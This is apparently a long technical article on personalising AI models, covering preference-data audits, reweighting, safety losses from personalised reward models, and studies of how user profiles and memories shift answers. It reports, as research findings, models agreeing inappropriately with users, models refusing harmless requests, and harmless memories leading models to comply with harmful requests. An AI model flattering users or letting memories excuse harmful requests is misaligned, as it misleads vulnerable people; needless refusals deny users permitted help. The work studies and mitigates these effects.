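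People's preferences differ greatly between feedback datasets. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but count against it in HH-RLHF. Informal language is also favoured in Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM it has the largest negative effect of the general features that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. A developer who mixes these sources may be training on contradictory preferences, and the largest source may have the most influence simply because of its size.

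Upvotes need particular care because they show only that a comment was popular with the people who read that thread. In the Reddit data, Movva and colleagues counted a comment as preferred if it had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as its rival, so a contemptuous comment could qualify in a forum whose readers upvote contempt. They also limited each forum to 1,000 examples, which stops a large forum from dominating the data but doesn't filter out harmful preferences from a small one. Breaking down the audit by forum would show where such preferences come from.

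A clear statistical result can be easy to misread. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically left or centre. The examples suggested that raters rejected these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to what they had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise it everywhere, including in answers to people who want to reduce their energy use. It could also learn to penalise warnings about diets, even if users had rejected them mainly because a model kept adding them to soup recipes.

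People's choices may also depend on how they feel at the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader records how open the user seems to disagreement. For contested claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin for agreement was 18.8 points when the user seemed defensive or wanted validation, and 6.0 points when the signals were mixed. The dieter might choose praise on a bad evening and the warning a week later. A reward model that treats both choices as equally informative will partly learn the first as a lasting preference.

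A company could mark ratings from conversations that show signs of distress and compare them with the same person's other ratings. If a preference appears only in the marked ratings, the company has good reason not to train on it. But this means guessing at people's mental health from their messages, which is intrusive and often wrong, and it misses anyone who is upset without showing it. At the least, the company should keep these marks out of user profiles and delete them after the audit.

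### Reweighting, relabelling and deleting

After finding a harmful preference, the developer has to decide what to do with the pairs that express it. Suppose that in 100 pairs about dieting, one response endorses the user's false claim and the other corrects it, and users chose the endorsement in 60 pairs and the correction in 40. If the developer leaves these pairs unchanged, they produce the same reward gap of 0.405 that took a model from 50% to 98% in the earlier calculation.

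The developer can multiply the training loss for each choice of a correction by 1.5. The 40 corrections then have a total weight of 60, and the gap becomes ln(60 / 60), or zero. Reversing ten of the 60 endorsements, or deleting 20 of them, also closes the gap.

| Repair | Endorsement against correction | Cost in this slice |
|---|---|---|
| Weight corrections by 1.5 | 60 to 60 | Some loss of precision |
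| Reverse 10 choices | 50 to 50 | Ten records contradict the users |
| Delete 20 choices | 40 to 40 | A fifth of the data |

Like the penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed, closing the gap only keeps the model where it started. To teach the model to correct people, the developer has to give corrections even more weight. With a weight of 3, corrections win two thirds of the weighted choices, and at a beta of 0.1, a model that initially endorsed the claim half the time would end up endorsing it in about one answer in a thousand. The developer is then deliberately overruling the raters, and should be sure that the claims are false.

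The weight of 1.5 is also a rough estimate, because it is based on only 100 choices. The true share of choices favouring endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%, which would put the balancing weight between 1 and 2.2.

Reweighting suits slices where people disagreed and the less popular choice is still reasonably common. It keeps every choice as the user made it, and in this example it loses little precision. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 120² / 150, or 96, so the 100 weighted pairs give about as much information as 96 unweighted ones. But if endorsement had won 95 of the 100 pairs, each correction would need a weight of 19, and the effective sample size would be only 19. The five corrections would carry half the total weight, so any quirk in them would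 influence the model. If they happened to be long, for example, the model might learn to write long answers about dieting. The developer should therefore repeat the audit on the weighted data.

For the dieter's own ten choices, all in favour of praise, there are no corrections to give extra weight to.

Relabelling is appropriate when a standard outside the data settles which response is better, for example when one response states a dangerous dose. Movva and colleagues tried it on the Arena votes against refusals. They reversed up to 1,000 labels, starting with the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its accuracy on everything else stayed within the margin of error. This is a large improvement for a small change, since the votes came from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000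 conversations. But the reward model still got more than half the safety questions wrong, and the researchers didn't train a language model with it.

The same correction affects evaluation, because Chatbot Arena votes also determine how models rank on a public leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the scores with reversed labels, 16 of 30 models gained or lost at least 50 points.

Starting with the strongest examples was important because, further down the list, the feature is more likely to pick out cases where a model refused a harmless request. Reversing those votes would teach a new model to do the same. Someone has to read a sample at each level and decide where to stop, which takes time, and some of the material is unpleasant to read.

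Using a language model to relabel all the feedback would introduce that model's own preferences. In MultiPref, a dataset in which people and GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs of responses, Findeis and colleagues measured the strength of the preference for longer responses at 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.30 to 0.37 for the human raters, with experts the lowest. An automatic relabeller should therefore change only the choices that break a specific rule.

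Relabelling causes a further problem in personalised training. If a company reverses the dieter's choices, its records will wrongly show that the dieter likes warnings. The reward model may then group the dieter with cautious users and mispredict the dieter's other preferences. The company would do better to keep the original choices for understanding the user and put the corrected labels in the pooled data, where they shape how the model answers everyone.

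If neither response is acceptable, the developer should delete the pair unless there is money to write a proper answer and add it as a third response. For example, if one response praises the starvation diet warmly and the other praises it coolly, a preference for either teaches the model to praise it. Deletion is inexpensive and leaves the model's existing behaviour on the topic unchanged. It can also remove the wrong people's choices. A filter for hostile language, for instance, may discard conversations in which members of the targeted group describe what others have said to them, so the developer should check whose data the filter removes.

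All of these repairs use preferences pooled across raters, so they don't restrain a personalised model. Movva and colleagues describe a way to limit what a model learns from each person. Using the Community Alignment dataset, which records who made each choice, they measured how much each feature's effect on those choices varied between raters. The preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists varied by far the most. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. They then fitted a personal weight for this feature alone and kept the pooled weights for all the others.

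With 16 conversations per person, this improved the prediction of a rater's remaining choices by 1.1% on a standard measure of ranking accuracy. The gain is small, as expected from a single preference about layout, and Movva and colleagues accept that less transparent methods may gain more. In return, the developer knows exactly what the model can learn about each user. With this restriction, the dieter's ten choices could affect whether an answer about the diet comes as a list, but not whether it includes the warning.

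Developers can also use the same data to decide which features to keep off the personal list. Movva and colleagues found several features whose effects differed by country, age, gender, education or politics. A developer who wants to exclude identity can test every candidate feature and leave out any whose effects differ between these groups. The test requires raters who have disclosed these details, and it doesn't replace the classifier test described earlier because it checks one feature at a time.

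## Training on individual users without weakening safety

Personalising a model can make it less safe even when the training data contains no harmful preferences. Dong and colleagues trained reward models on individual users' choices, then tested them on general questions about safety and reasoning. Some of the models became worse at ranking safe answers above unsafe ones, even where the users' preferences concerned only expertise, informativeness and style. Dong and colleagues call such losses the personalisation tax.

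### The test before and after personalisation

The researchers compared eight ways of predicting which of two responses a user would choose. Two were not personalised: an unchanged existing reward model and a single model trained on everyone's choices. Individual training gave each user a separate model, while conditional training put the user's ID at the start of a shared model's prompt. Three other methods adapted a shared model using either a learned vector for each user or a set of the user's earlier choices. The eighth put the user's three most relevant earlier choices into a language model's prompt and had it predict the next one. Most of the models were versions of Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023.

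The choices came from three datasets. TL;DR contains people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and Dong and colleagues used those of the five most active annotators. The other two were PersonalLLM, with eight reward models acting as users, and P-SOUPS, with six simulated users.

Personalisation helped most where users disagreed. On P-SOUPS, the pooled model predicted 49% of choices, individual models 80%, and the best method, Personalized RM, 86%. On TL;DR, where the annotators mostly agreed, the three scored 64%, 62% and 68% respectively.

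To test safety, Dong and colleagues further trained a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning on each dataset. Before and after this training, they ran RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. For example, a pair might contain a refusal of a dangerous request and an answer that complies. The table gives the percentage of pairs the model ranked correctly.

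| Training | Safety: TL;DR | Safety: PersonalLLM | Safety: P-SOUPS | Reasoning: TL;DR | Reasoning: PersonalLLM | Reasoning: P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 92 | 92 | 92 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Individual | 93 | 88 | 82 | 84 | 83 | 77 |
| Conditional | 93 | 83 | 70 | 83 | 75 | 54 |
| Pooled | 87 | 83 | 70 | 83 | 75 | 58 |

Training on individual users did not lower the safety score on TL;DR, but lowered it by four points on PersonalLLM and ten on P-SOUPS. The paper's abstract reports "up to 20% safety misalignment", but the largest of these drops, from 92 to 82, is about 11%. The individual models did lose 20 points on P-SOUPS in ordinary chat, from 96 to 76. The scores are presumably averages over users, so some users' models may have lost more safety than the table shows.

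P-SOUPS follows the common precaution of including only balanced preferences unrelated to identity, yet it produced the largest losses. Restricting the preference dimensions therefore did not prevent the tax in this test. It may still have prevented other harms, such as a model learning to praise one user's diet. RewardBench would not detect these because it uses the same questions for everyone. Dong and colleagues also had no version of P-SOUPS with identity-related preferences for comparison.

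### Why the scores fell

The pooled model lost more safety than the individual models on all three datasets, although it learned nothing about any particular person. Fitting a model to individuals therefore can't be the whole cause, and "personalisation tax" may be a misleading name for the loss. Further training on almost any new data may be enough to cause it. The first risk listed in *Personalization Meets Safety*, a survey of the field by Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), is that training on a user's data can weaken a model's safety even when the data are benign.

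Contradictory labels probably increased the loss of safety. In P-SOUPS, at least one user disagrees with the others on every pair, so the pooled model was trained on opposite labels for the same responses. It predicted choices no better than chance, and fitting the contradictory labels may have overwritten what it had learned before. The conditional model also failed to learn the users' preferences and lost just as much safety. The individual models had consistent labels, learned something from them and lost less safety.

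A harmless taste can also conflict with safety directly. Someone who always picks the more informative response trains the reward model to favour detail, and a refusal to explain how to make a weapon contains less detail than an explanation. If this is what happened, reward models trained on users who prefer brief answers should have kept more of their ability to recognise a good refusal than those trained on users who prefer detailed answers. A developer can check this by breaking down the safety scores by user preference.

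Limiting which parameters change didn't solve the problem. Dong and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small added set, for all three kinds of further training. A more promising remedy, which they did not try, is to mix ordinary safety comparisons into each user's training data, so that training corrects the model if it starts getting those comparisons wrong.

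Two of the three datasets used simulated users, who never contradict themselves, and the base model is old. The experiment tested only reward models and did not use them to train a model that writes answers. Later work supports the concern but does not repeat the test. Luo and colleagues rely on research into fine-tuning in general for the effect of benign data. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* found that assistants with harmless memories of a user complied with harmful requests more often than assistants without them, but the study involved no training. How much safety a current model would lose is therefore unknown, but a developer can measure the loss in a particular system by running a safety benchmark before and after training, with a pooled model as a control.

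### What individual training preserves

The same study's results are a strong argument for personalisation. For the PersonalLLM user who sided with the majority on 33% of pairs, the pooled model predicted only 35% of choices correctly, so always picking the response it scored lower would have been more accurate. A separate model for this user was right 71% of the time.

The user here is a reward model, and its disagreement with the others may reflect a flaw rather than different preferences. But a real person with unusual tastes would also disagree with the others, and a better general model may not help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested general reward models on individual users' preferences and found that model size was not closely linked to performance. In one family, the 20-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 7-billion-parameter model in all three subject areas.

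Separate models need a lot of data, however. Individual models predicted an average of 85% of new PersonalLLM users' choices, but they needed each user's full set of choices to do so. Using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%, about the same as the pooled model's 74%. One of the shared methods, group preference optimisation, reached 83% from only 30 choices, because it had learned from many users how to predict a person's choices from a few examples. It was less dependable for the original eight users, predicting 81% of the unusual user's choices but less than 50% for two of the others.

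### Mixing a personal and a shared loss

Personalized RM, the most accurate method on average, trains one model on two tasks at once. For every preference pair, the model predicts the choice twice, once with the vector that represents the user and once with a vector for a generic user. Training minimises the average of

loss = −[α × ln P(choice | user) + (1 − α) × ln P(choice | generic user)]

where P is the probability that the model gives to the choice the person made. At α = 1 only the personal prediction counts, and at α = 0 the model learns what people choose on average. Values in between let users with little data benefit from what the model has learned about everyone else.

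This is a weaker restraint than it looks. The shared term keeps the generic prediction sensible, but nothing in the formula penalises the distance between that prediction and the dieter's. The two affect each other only because they share many parameters. For any α above zero, ten unanimous choices of praise still push the dieter's own rewards for the chosen and rejected responses ever further apart. Similarly, safety comparisons added only to the shared term would protect the generic user. To protect the dieter, the developer also has to train on those comparisons with the dieter's vector in place.

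Sharing a model between users also makes it somewhat less accurate for unusual users. Personalized RM predicted 57% of the choices made by the unusual user in PersonalLLM, 14 percentage points fewer than a separate model did. The loss can be larger when users disagree and data are scarce. With 1,000 training examples from P-SOUPS, individual models averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 55% for Personalized RM. With 10,000 examples, Personalized RM was more accurate than the individual models.

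One simulated user is weak evidence of a general pattern, but *PAFO* found the same gap between whole groups. It counted the 15% of PersonalLLM users with the least common preferences as a minority. In a second dataset, DSP, each user has one of five preference types, three of which are each held by 5% of users. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly. P-RLHF is another name for the mixed-loss method, and reweighting gives minority examples extra weight in training.

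| Method | PersonalLLM: minority | PersonalLLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 57 | 88 | 31 | 79 |
| P-RLHF | 70 | 89 | 70 | 78 |
| Reweighting | 73 | 90 | 73 | 76 |
| PAFO | 75 | 91 | 74 | 79 |

PAFO begins with a model trained on all users and trains copies of it further on minority groups. These specialists do well on their own group but badly on others. On DSP, they predicted 83% of minority choices but only 49% of majority ones. A final model then learns from users' choices and also learns to match the probability that the specialist for each user's group gives for each pair. PAFO needs group labels during training but not afterwards.

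PAFO's improvement over the pooled model is large, but its lead over reweighting on PersonalLLM is small. The minority accuracies there are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests about 300 test choices. If so, PAFO got five more right than reweighting did. Even with PAFO, the minority remained 16 points behind the majority. *PAFO* did not test safety, so its warning about harmful preferences remains untested.

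### Pulling small samples towards the population

The simple prior described earlier added one imaginary choice in each direction. A developer can instead add m imaginary choices that divide as the population does. If a user made a certain kind of choice k times out of n, and a share s of the population makes the same choice, this gives

estimated share = (k + m × s) / (n + m)

The imaginary choices dominate at first and matter less as the user's own record grows. In the following example, m is 20. A third of other people choose praise for the diet, as in the earlier pooled example, and 5% (an invented figure) prefer one-word answers. The dieter has chosen praise ten times out of ten, and the terse user has chosen one-word answers just as consistently.

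| User | Share in the population | Estimate after ten choices | Unanimous choices needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dieter | 33% | 56% | 7 |
| Terse user | 5% | 37% | 19 |

The method restrains the terse user instead of the dieter, because it measures how rare a preference is, and the terse user's harmless preference is rarer than the dieter's harmful one. Training then magnifies the difference. If each model starts out equally likely to give either kind of answer and beta is 0.1, the dieter's model ends up praising the diet in 90% of its answers, while the terse user's model gives a short answer less than once in 200.

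Developers can reduce this drawback by using a different m for each dimension. With an m of 2 for length, the terse user's estimate after ten choices is 84%. A large m makes sense for tone, where an exaggerated preference does more harm. But no value of m blocks a harmful preference permanently. After the dieter has chosen praise 200 times, the estimate is 94% even with an m of 20.

### Learning weights over a fixed set of features

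The amount of data a user provides matters less if there is little for the model to learn from it. In a reward-feature model, which Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe, many people's choices determine a set of features of responses. The developer then freezes the features and fits only one weight per feature for each new user. The user's reward is the weighted sum

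r(user) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … 

Barreto and colleagues tested this on 500 simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 simple features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model had to discover these features for itself. After ten choices from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's other choices, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten choices in a prompt, did no better than chance. Features from an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between raters, gave no advantage over a model that didn't adapt, apparently because averaging over people had removed the differences that personalisation depends on.

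A fixed set of features limits what the model can learn from one person's data, but the developer may not know what it can still learn, because learned features have no names. One feature might respond to both warm wording and agreement, so a user who wanted only warmth would get both. Movva and colleagues used a personal weight for one named feature, which is easier to check but learns less.

Users lose out if no feature corresponds to what they want. If none of the original raters cared whether answers mentioned their sources, the model may have no feature for it, and someone who does care can't teach it by making more choices. Barreto and colleagues' analysis of prediction error points to a remedy. With many raters, their bound on the gap between training error and error on new people shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of

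(W / n + B) / m

Here m is the number of raters, n is the number of choices each makes, W is how much the error varies within one person's choices, and B is how much its average varies between people. More raters reduce both terms, but more choices per rater reduce only the first. For a fixed budget, the bound is therefore lowest when every choice comes from a different person. Each rater has to make several choices for the model to learn how raters differ, but a developer who wants to serve unusual people should still recruit widely.

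How the weights are fitted also affects safety. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of weighted sum and estimates a new user's weights from 10 to 20 questions, each chosen to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Real users preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time. To stop the weights from becoming extreme, the method adds a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. This is a sensible default for a stylistic feature such as the use of adverbs. But if one feature is safety, a weight near zero amounts to assuming that the user doesn't care about it. A penalty on the distance from the population's average weights would keep the usual concern for safety until the user's choices outweighed it.

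Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling has a similar effect because every user starts from the same weights. During training, it adjusts these weights on a tenth of a user's choices, tests the result on the rest, and uses the errors to improve both the starting weights and the shared reward functions. A new user's weights then move only one step, so ten unanimous choices can't make the reward gap grow without limit. On PRISM, accuracy for people in the training set fell from 64.8% to 63.1% when Cai and colleagues fitted each user's weights separately.

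They also report that the model's accuracy averaged only 37.9% for the worst-served tenth of users. This may be weak evidence about unusual preferences, because with few test choices per person, some people get low scores by bad luck. If each person had ten test choices and the model's true accuracy was 65% for everyone, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. The group comparison in *PAFO* is better evidence because the paper defined its minority by preference rather than by test score.

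### Safety as a minimum requirement

Barreto and colleagues suggest adding handcrafted features for agreed standards such as safety. If the model fits the safety weight to each user's choices, the dieter's choices may make that weight negative. The developer can prevent this by setting one positive weight for everyone and adding the safety score to the user's reward. However, the dieter's reward could still outweigh that score.

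Suppose the model has drafted three replies to the dieter. A separate model scores each reply for safety from 0 to 1, and the developer multiplies this score by 4. The table shows the totals now and after further training has doubled the dieter's rewards.

| Reply | Safety score | User reward now | Total now | User reward later | Total later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the diet | 0.1 | 5 | 5.4 | 10 | 10.4 |
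| Kind warning | 0.9 | 2 | 5.6 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Curt warning | 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |

The kind warning narrowly wins at first, but the praise later wins easily because its lead in user reward grows from 3 to 6. The praise wins whenever that lead exceeds the safety weight times the difference in safety, here 4 × 0.8, or 3.2. A weight of 8 would raise the limit to 6.4, but unanimous choices can push the user reward past any limit. A weighted sum is dependable only if the developer also caps the user reward. If the dieter's rewards could never differ by more than 3, a weight of 4 would always make the warning win.

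Developers can instead make safety a minimum requirement. If a reply needs a safety score of at least 0.8, the praise is ruled out, however much the dieter would like it. Of the two remaining warnings, the kind one has the higher user reward and is selected, so the dieter still gets some of the benefit of personalisation.

The safety requirement has to apply to each reply, because safe answers to ordinary questions can offset dangerous ones in an average. If 2% of a user's questions are about dieting and the replies to them score 0.1 for safety, while the other replies score 0.95, the average is still 0.93.

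Cai and colleagues propose two ways to enforce shared limits but tested neither. One is to build safety constraints into the training of the reward functions, and the other is to have a shared safety model screen out unsafe replies. Given Dong and colleagues' results, the shared model has an advantage because personalisation can't erode it as long as the developer never trains it on users' preferences, though it doesn't address the loss of reasoning ability.

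Screening misses some unsafe drafts, and a strong user reward can favour the ones that get through. Suppose the safety model wrongly passes 2% of unsafe replies, and 20 of the 40 drafts for a question are unsafe. If the errors are independent, at least one unsafe draft gets through about a third of the time, and the dieter's reward will probably select it. Writing fewer drafts lowers the risk, as does having a second safety model check the winning reply.

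For people with unusual but harmless preferences, a minimum requirement interferes less than the other restraints, because it affects only replies that fail it. The terse user gets a longer answer about the maximum dose of a medicine and one-word answers to nearly everything else. The requirement interferes more with someone whose harmless requests the safety model often rates as dangerous, such as a crime novelist who wants realistic poisonings. More training on the novelist's choices won't help, because user reward doesn't count toward the minimum. The developer would have to correct the safety model, using examples of harmless requests that it has wrongly blocked.

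## Handling profiles and memory when the model answers

A company can take every precaution described so far and lose much of the benefit when it switches on the assistant's memory. Suppose it has removed all conversations about dieting from the training data and personalises only the length and layout of the model's answers. On Monday, a dieter mentions eating 400 calories a day and thanks the assistant for being encouraging. The memory system stores both details and inserts them ahead of later questions. When the dieter asks on Wednesday whether skipping dinner was a good idea, the prompt includes details that suggest they hope the answer is yes.

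The model can act on the profile without any training on the dieter's choices. It has learned from ordinary text which answers suit which kinds of people, and developers train assistants to use whatever the prompt contains. Cleaning the preference data removes neither ability. No training takes place at this point, so the earlier formula can't predict how far the profile will shift answers towards the dieter's preferences. The developer has to measure the shift by comparing answers with and without the profile.

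### One paragraph about the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues made this comparison with SycoDrift, the set of test messages they also used in their training experiment. They wrote each of the 3,298 messages for one of 953 invented people. Fourteen models answered the messages in 13 conditions, which differed only in what came before the message. One condition had nothing before it. Two others added a one-paragraph profile, in one case of the person the message was written for and in the other of someone very different. The remaining ten added 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation (more than 20,000 words), with or without the matching person's profile at the start.

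Placing a matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% of answers to 29%. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The table gives the change from the simplest condition, in percentage points.

| Earlier conversation | Without profile | With matching profile |
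|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +7.0 |
| Maths, science and coding questions | −1.5 | +2.4 |
| The matching person's conversations | +1.7 | +3.5 |
| Another person's conversations | +2.2 | +5.0 |

Each model answered the same messages in every condition, so differences between messages can't explain these results. The profile of a very different person raised the rate by only 0.35 points, which could be chance, so adding just any profile isn't enough. Prompt length isn't the cause either, because the technical conversation slightly lowered the rate. Putting that conversation between the profile and the message reduced the profile's own effect from 6.97 points to 3.87. The matching person's conversations reduced it to 1.82, perhaps because they already contained much of the same information.

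Another person's conversations raised agreement at least as much as the matching person's did, and a mixture with a tenth personal material had about as much effect as one with half. Personal talk of any kind may make these models more agreeable, but the experiment doesn't establish why.

The controls also don't show whether the matching profile had its effect because it described the user or because it was relevant to the topic. The researchers wrote each message for a particular person, so the matching profile fitted both. The dieter's profile, for example, gives a model reasons to approve of fasting that a hiker's profile doesn't. A further condition could separate these explanations by presenting the same background as a description of the user's friend.

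Some of the profiles described people who find disagreement uncomfortable. If a developer deleted those descriptions, most of the profiles' effect on inappropriate agreement would probably remain. In the paper's pooled estimate, a matching profile multiplied the odds of inappropriate agreement by 1.58, and this effect was only about 7% larger for each standard deviation increase in discomfort with disagreement, as scored by two language models. The profile's effect was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims.

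Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use, because invented people express their preferences more plainly than real people do. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, and reasoning might strengthen or weaken the effect.

### Profiles from real conversations

Real users can produce large effects too. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students put their usual queries to a chatbot for two weeks, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and counted the answers that didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

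Without any context, this happened in 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 73% of GPT 4.1 Mini's, with the other models in between. Adding a memory profile that a language model had distilled from a student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The full conversations had a smaller effect than the profile on the first three models (12, 2 and 4 points respectively), but raised Llama 4 Scout's rate by 25 points.

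The conflicts were the same for every student, so a match between profile and topic can't explain these increases. The instructions might explain them, because the prompt that contained the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and no condition gave that instruction without a profile. A developer who sees a similar increase should try rewriting the instruction before concluding that the memory caused it.

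Jain and colleagues also tested conversations unrelated to the students. These raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas the technical conversation in the SycoDrift experiment lowered it slightly. Whether unrelated text is harmless seems to depend on the text and the model.

### Why 61.7% and 7 points don't compare

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* looks at a wider range of side effects. Its benchmark, PRISK, has 3,000 questions and scenarios. Thirteen models answered with a user profile, with memories retrieved from invented conversations, with both, or with neither. The profile covered ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences.

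The paper reports that personalisation lowered scores by an average of 45.9% for irrelevant personalisation, 41.7% for preference narrowing and 61.7% for sycophancy. Irrelevant personalisation means bringing up personal details that the question doesn't call for, such as mentioning the user's job when answering a sum. Preference narrowing means leaving out options the user would have found useful. The table shows the average scores behind these figures, on scales from 0 to 100 where higher is better.

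| Measure | Neither | Memories only | Profile only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| Useful options included | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

Each reported percentage is the number of points lost between the first column and the last. For sycophancy, a language model rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 100-point scale. A loss of 61.7 points means that the average rating fell from about 4.5 to 2.0, not that 61.7% more answers were sycophantic. If every answer slipped from 5 to 4, the score would drop by 25 points, even if none of the answers endorsed anything false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 6.97 points are the share of answers that became inappropriate, so dividing one figure by the other would be meaningless.

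The first score was bound to start near 100, because a model can't mention a profile it hasn't seen. The sycophancy rating measured how far an answer had moved from a general one towards the user's preferences, but on a matter of taste the user may want that shift.

The figure for useful options is easier to interpret because it is a share, and it fell by half. The size of the drop is still uncertain, because a separate regression in the paper puts the profile's effect at about 5.5 points while the averages in the table imply 38, and there is no explanation for the difference in the main text. The missing options varied with users' gender, age and health, so a profile can bring back the stereotypes that a developer tried to keep out of the training data.

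Profiles did more damage than memories on all three measures. This comparison slightly favours memories, because in the memories-only condition the system first decided whether a question needed any, so some answers may have been generated without them.

### Beliefs that return in the answer

PRISK tested whether a stated preference was causing a model's lean by reversing the preference in the profile and asking again. The answer switched to the opposite side 94.8% of the time, so the models were evidently following the profile on these questions.

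Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, looked for something similar in ChatGPT. They gave it four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They supplied the opinions through either ChatGPT's memory or its custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves. They then asked it eight questions, mostly on other subjects.

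When asked for three ways to improve the world, the version of the model with Republican opinions in its instructions recommended securing borders and supporting church programmes, while the version with Democratic opinions recommended universal education and action on climate change. The two versions hardly differed in their answers about recent scientific developments and the effects of climate change.

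The study is small, and the researchers asked most questions only once per version, so some of the differences are due to chance. On average, Republican and Democratic answers shared 24% of their distinct words, but the two Republican versions, one using memory and the other custom instructions, shared only 23%, so word overlap can't show that politics caused the differences. The contrast in recommendations is more convincing, and it fits the result of reversing preferences.

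Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also found that ChatGPT didn't store all opinions equally readily. It saved one account's support for diversity programmes at the first mention, though that mention followed a long discussion of abortion. The other account sent twenty messages opposing such programmes, and ChatGPT saved nothing from them until the researchers told it to remember the opinion. With only one account on each side, the difference may be due to how these particular conversations went, but it suggests that users can't easily predict what a memory will contain.

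A model can infer a user's political opinions even when they are kept out of the profile. Jain and colleagues asked two models to describe each student's politics from conversations that were largely about coursework and everyday matters. The students considered the description reasonably accurate in 71% of cases for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. On average, access to the conversations did not move the models' explanations of policy closer to the students' views, but when the model had inferred those views correctly, it moved them closer by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

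### Harmless memories and harmful requests

The hiker whose memories led an assistant to misread a harmful request is one example of a wider pattern. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* tested five models with five memory systems, and harmless memories raised the average rate of harmful answers in every combination. The paper reports increases of 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the rate without memories. The smallest was a rise from 23.1% to 26.8%, which is less than four percentage points, and the largest was a rise from 9.0% to 30.9%, which is about 22 points.

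When the researchers added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money worries, to the model's memory, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. A shared theme seems to provide an innocent explanation for the request. The effect also varied between the ten invented users. When the researchers reworded the requests to suit each user, the largest increase in harmful answers was for a bereaved user who relied on the assistant for emotional support.

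### What to store

These findings leave a developer with several choices, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Choice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Store general summaries instead of detailed memories | Indirect, from comparing existing systems |
| Store format preferences but not beliefs | Untested |
| Tell the model to disregard irrelevant memories | Tested, with partial success |
| Withhold the profile for some questions | Removal tested, but not a rule for when to do it |
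| Compare answers with and without the profile | Established as a research method |

A model's memory of a dieter might read "eats 400 calories a day, likes encouragement, prefers short answers". The calorie intake is a fact that could make answers safer. The preference for short answers affects format and is mostly harmless. The preference for encouragement affects what the model says about the diet, so the company should leave it out.

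Free text makes this separation difficult, because a phrase such as "keep it positive" can refer to tone or to conclusions. The company could instead store format preferences in fixed fields. A length field that accepts only "short", "medium" or "long" can't contain a belief. Practical needs, such as food without pork, can go in a separate list that the user writes and can edit.

The system can then decide what to say before it adjusts the wording, as suggested earlier for formality. It drafts an answer using only the question and any relevant needs, then applies the format fields in a second call. The second call adds time and cost. Shortening an answer can also remove a warning, so the system has to check that the revised answer keeps the warnings and doses. None of the studies above tried this arrangement.

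*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* found that Mem0, a memory system that stores relatively abstract summaries, caused the smallest increase in harmful answers with four of the five models. This supports storing less detail but doesn't prove that it helps, because the memory systems also differ in other ways.

### When to withhold the profile

The mildest intervention leaves the profile in the prompt and asks the model to use it with care. The PRISK researchers tested this by having five models consider, before answering, whether the personal information was necessary. The results suggest that a model can stop mentioning a profile but still follow it. The average score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 53 to 91. Sycophancy resistance rose from about 12 to 40, still far below the 81 that the same models scored without personal information. The share of useful options rose only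 from 35% to 43%, compared with 81% without personal information.

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* describes a more specific reminder, in which the system identifies memories that might excuse the request and tells the model not to use them as an excuse. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced harmful answers by about 27% on average across three memory systems. With two of the systems, the model gave harmful answers less often than it did without any memories. With the third, it gave them slightly more often than without memories, and it also became noticeably worse at answering ordinary questions about the user's past.

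Withholding a profile means leaving it out of the prompt. The studies' conditions without a profile show the effect of doing this. For GPT-4o Mini, it would undo the whole rise of 21.4 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest excluding profiles when a question calls for correction or disagreement, but they didn't test a rule for recognising such questions.

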